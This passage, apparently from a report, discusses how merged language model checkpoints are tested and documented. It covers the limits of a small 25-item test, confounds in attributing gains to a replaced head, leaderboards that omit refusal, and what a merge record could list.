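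Helix says that the test does not prove a general gain in accuracy. The test is also too small to rule out a loss, because a result of 20 out of 25 is compatible with a true success rate of about 61% to 91%. Two models with the same total may also have succeeded at different tasks. The published tests do not cover refusal.

The account also cannot show what the head contributed, because the new checkpoint is 2.6 GB smaller despite its larger head, so other parts must have changed too. To isolate the head's effect, Helix would have to run the old checkpoint with only the head replaced. Switching to a 16-bit head is also a milder change than taking a head from another model, because the 16-bit head is a more exact copy of the one the layers were trained with.

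There is little evidence about what other developers check before publishing a merge. Song and Zheng write that the community has settled on public leaderboards, which rank models by their average score on standard benchmarks, and that the field still has no standard protocol for testing merges. Leaderboard averages can easily hide the loss of a single skill, and they usually leave out refusal. The first Chimera model was likewise released with no benchmark for refusal.

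Hitit and colleagues call for careful monitoring of merged models and documentation of the checkpoints. They warn that combining models without knowing what data they were trained on can amplify unwanted behaviour, misinformation or privacy risks from individual parents. A useful record would name the exact revision of every parent and of the ancestor, the merging method and its coefficients, and the source of the tokenizer and chat template. It would also list each test with its number of prompts and the parents' scores, including the tests on which the merged model did worse.
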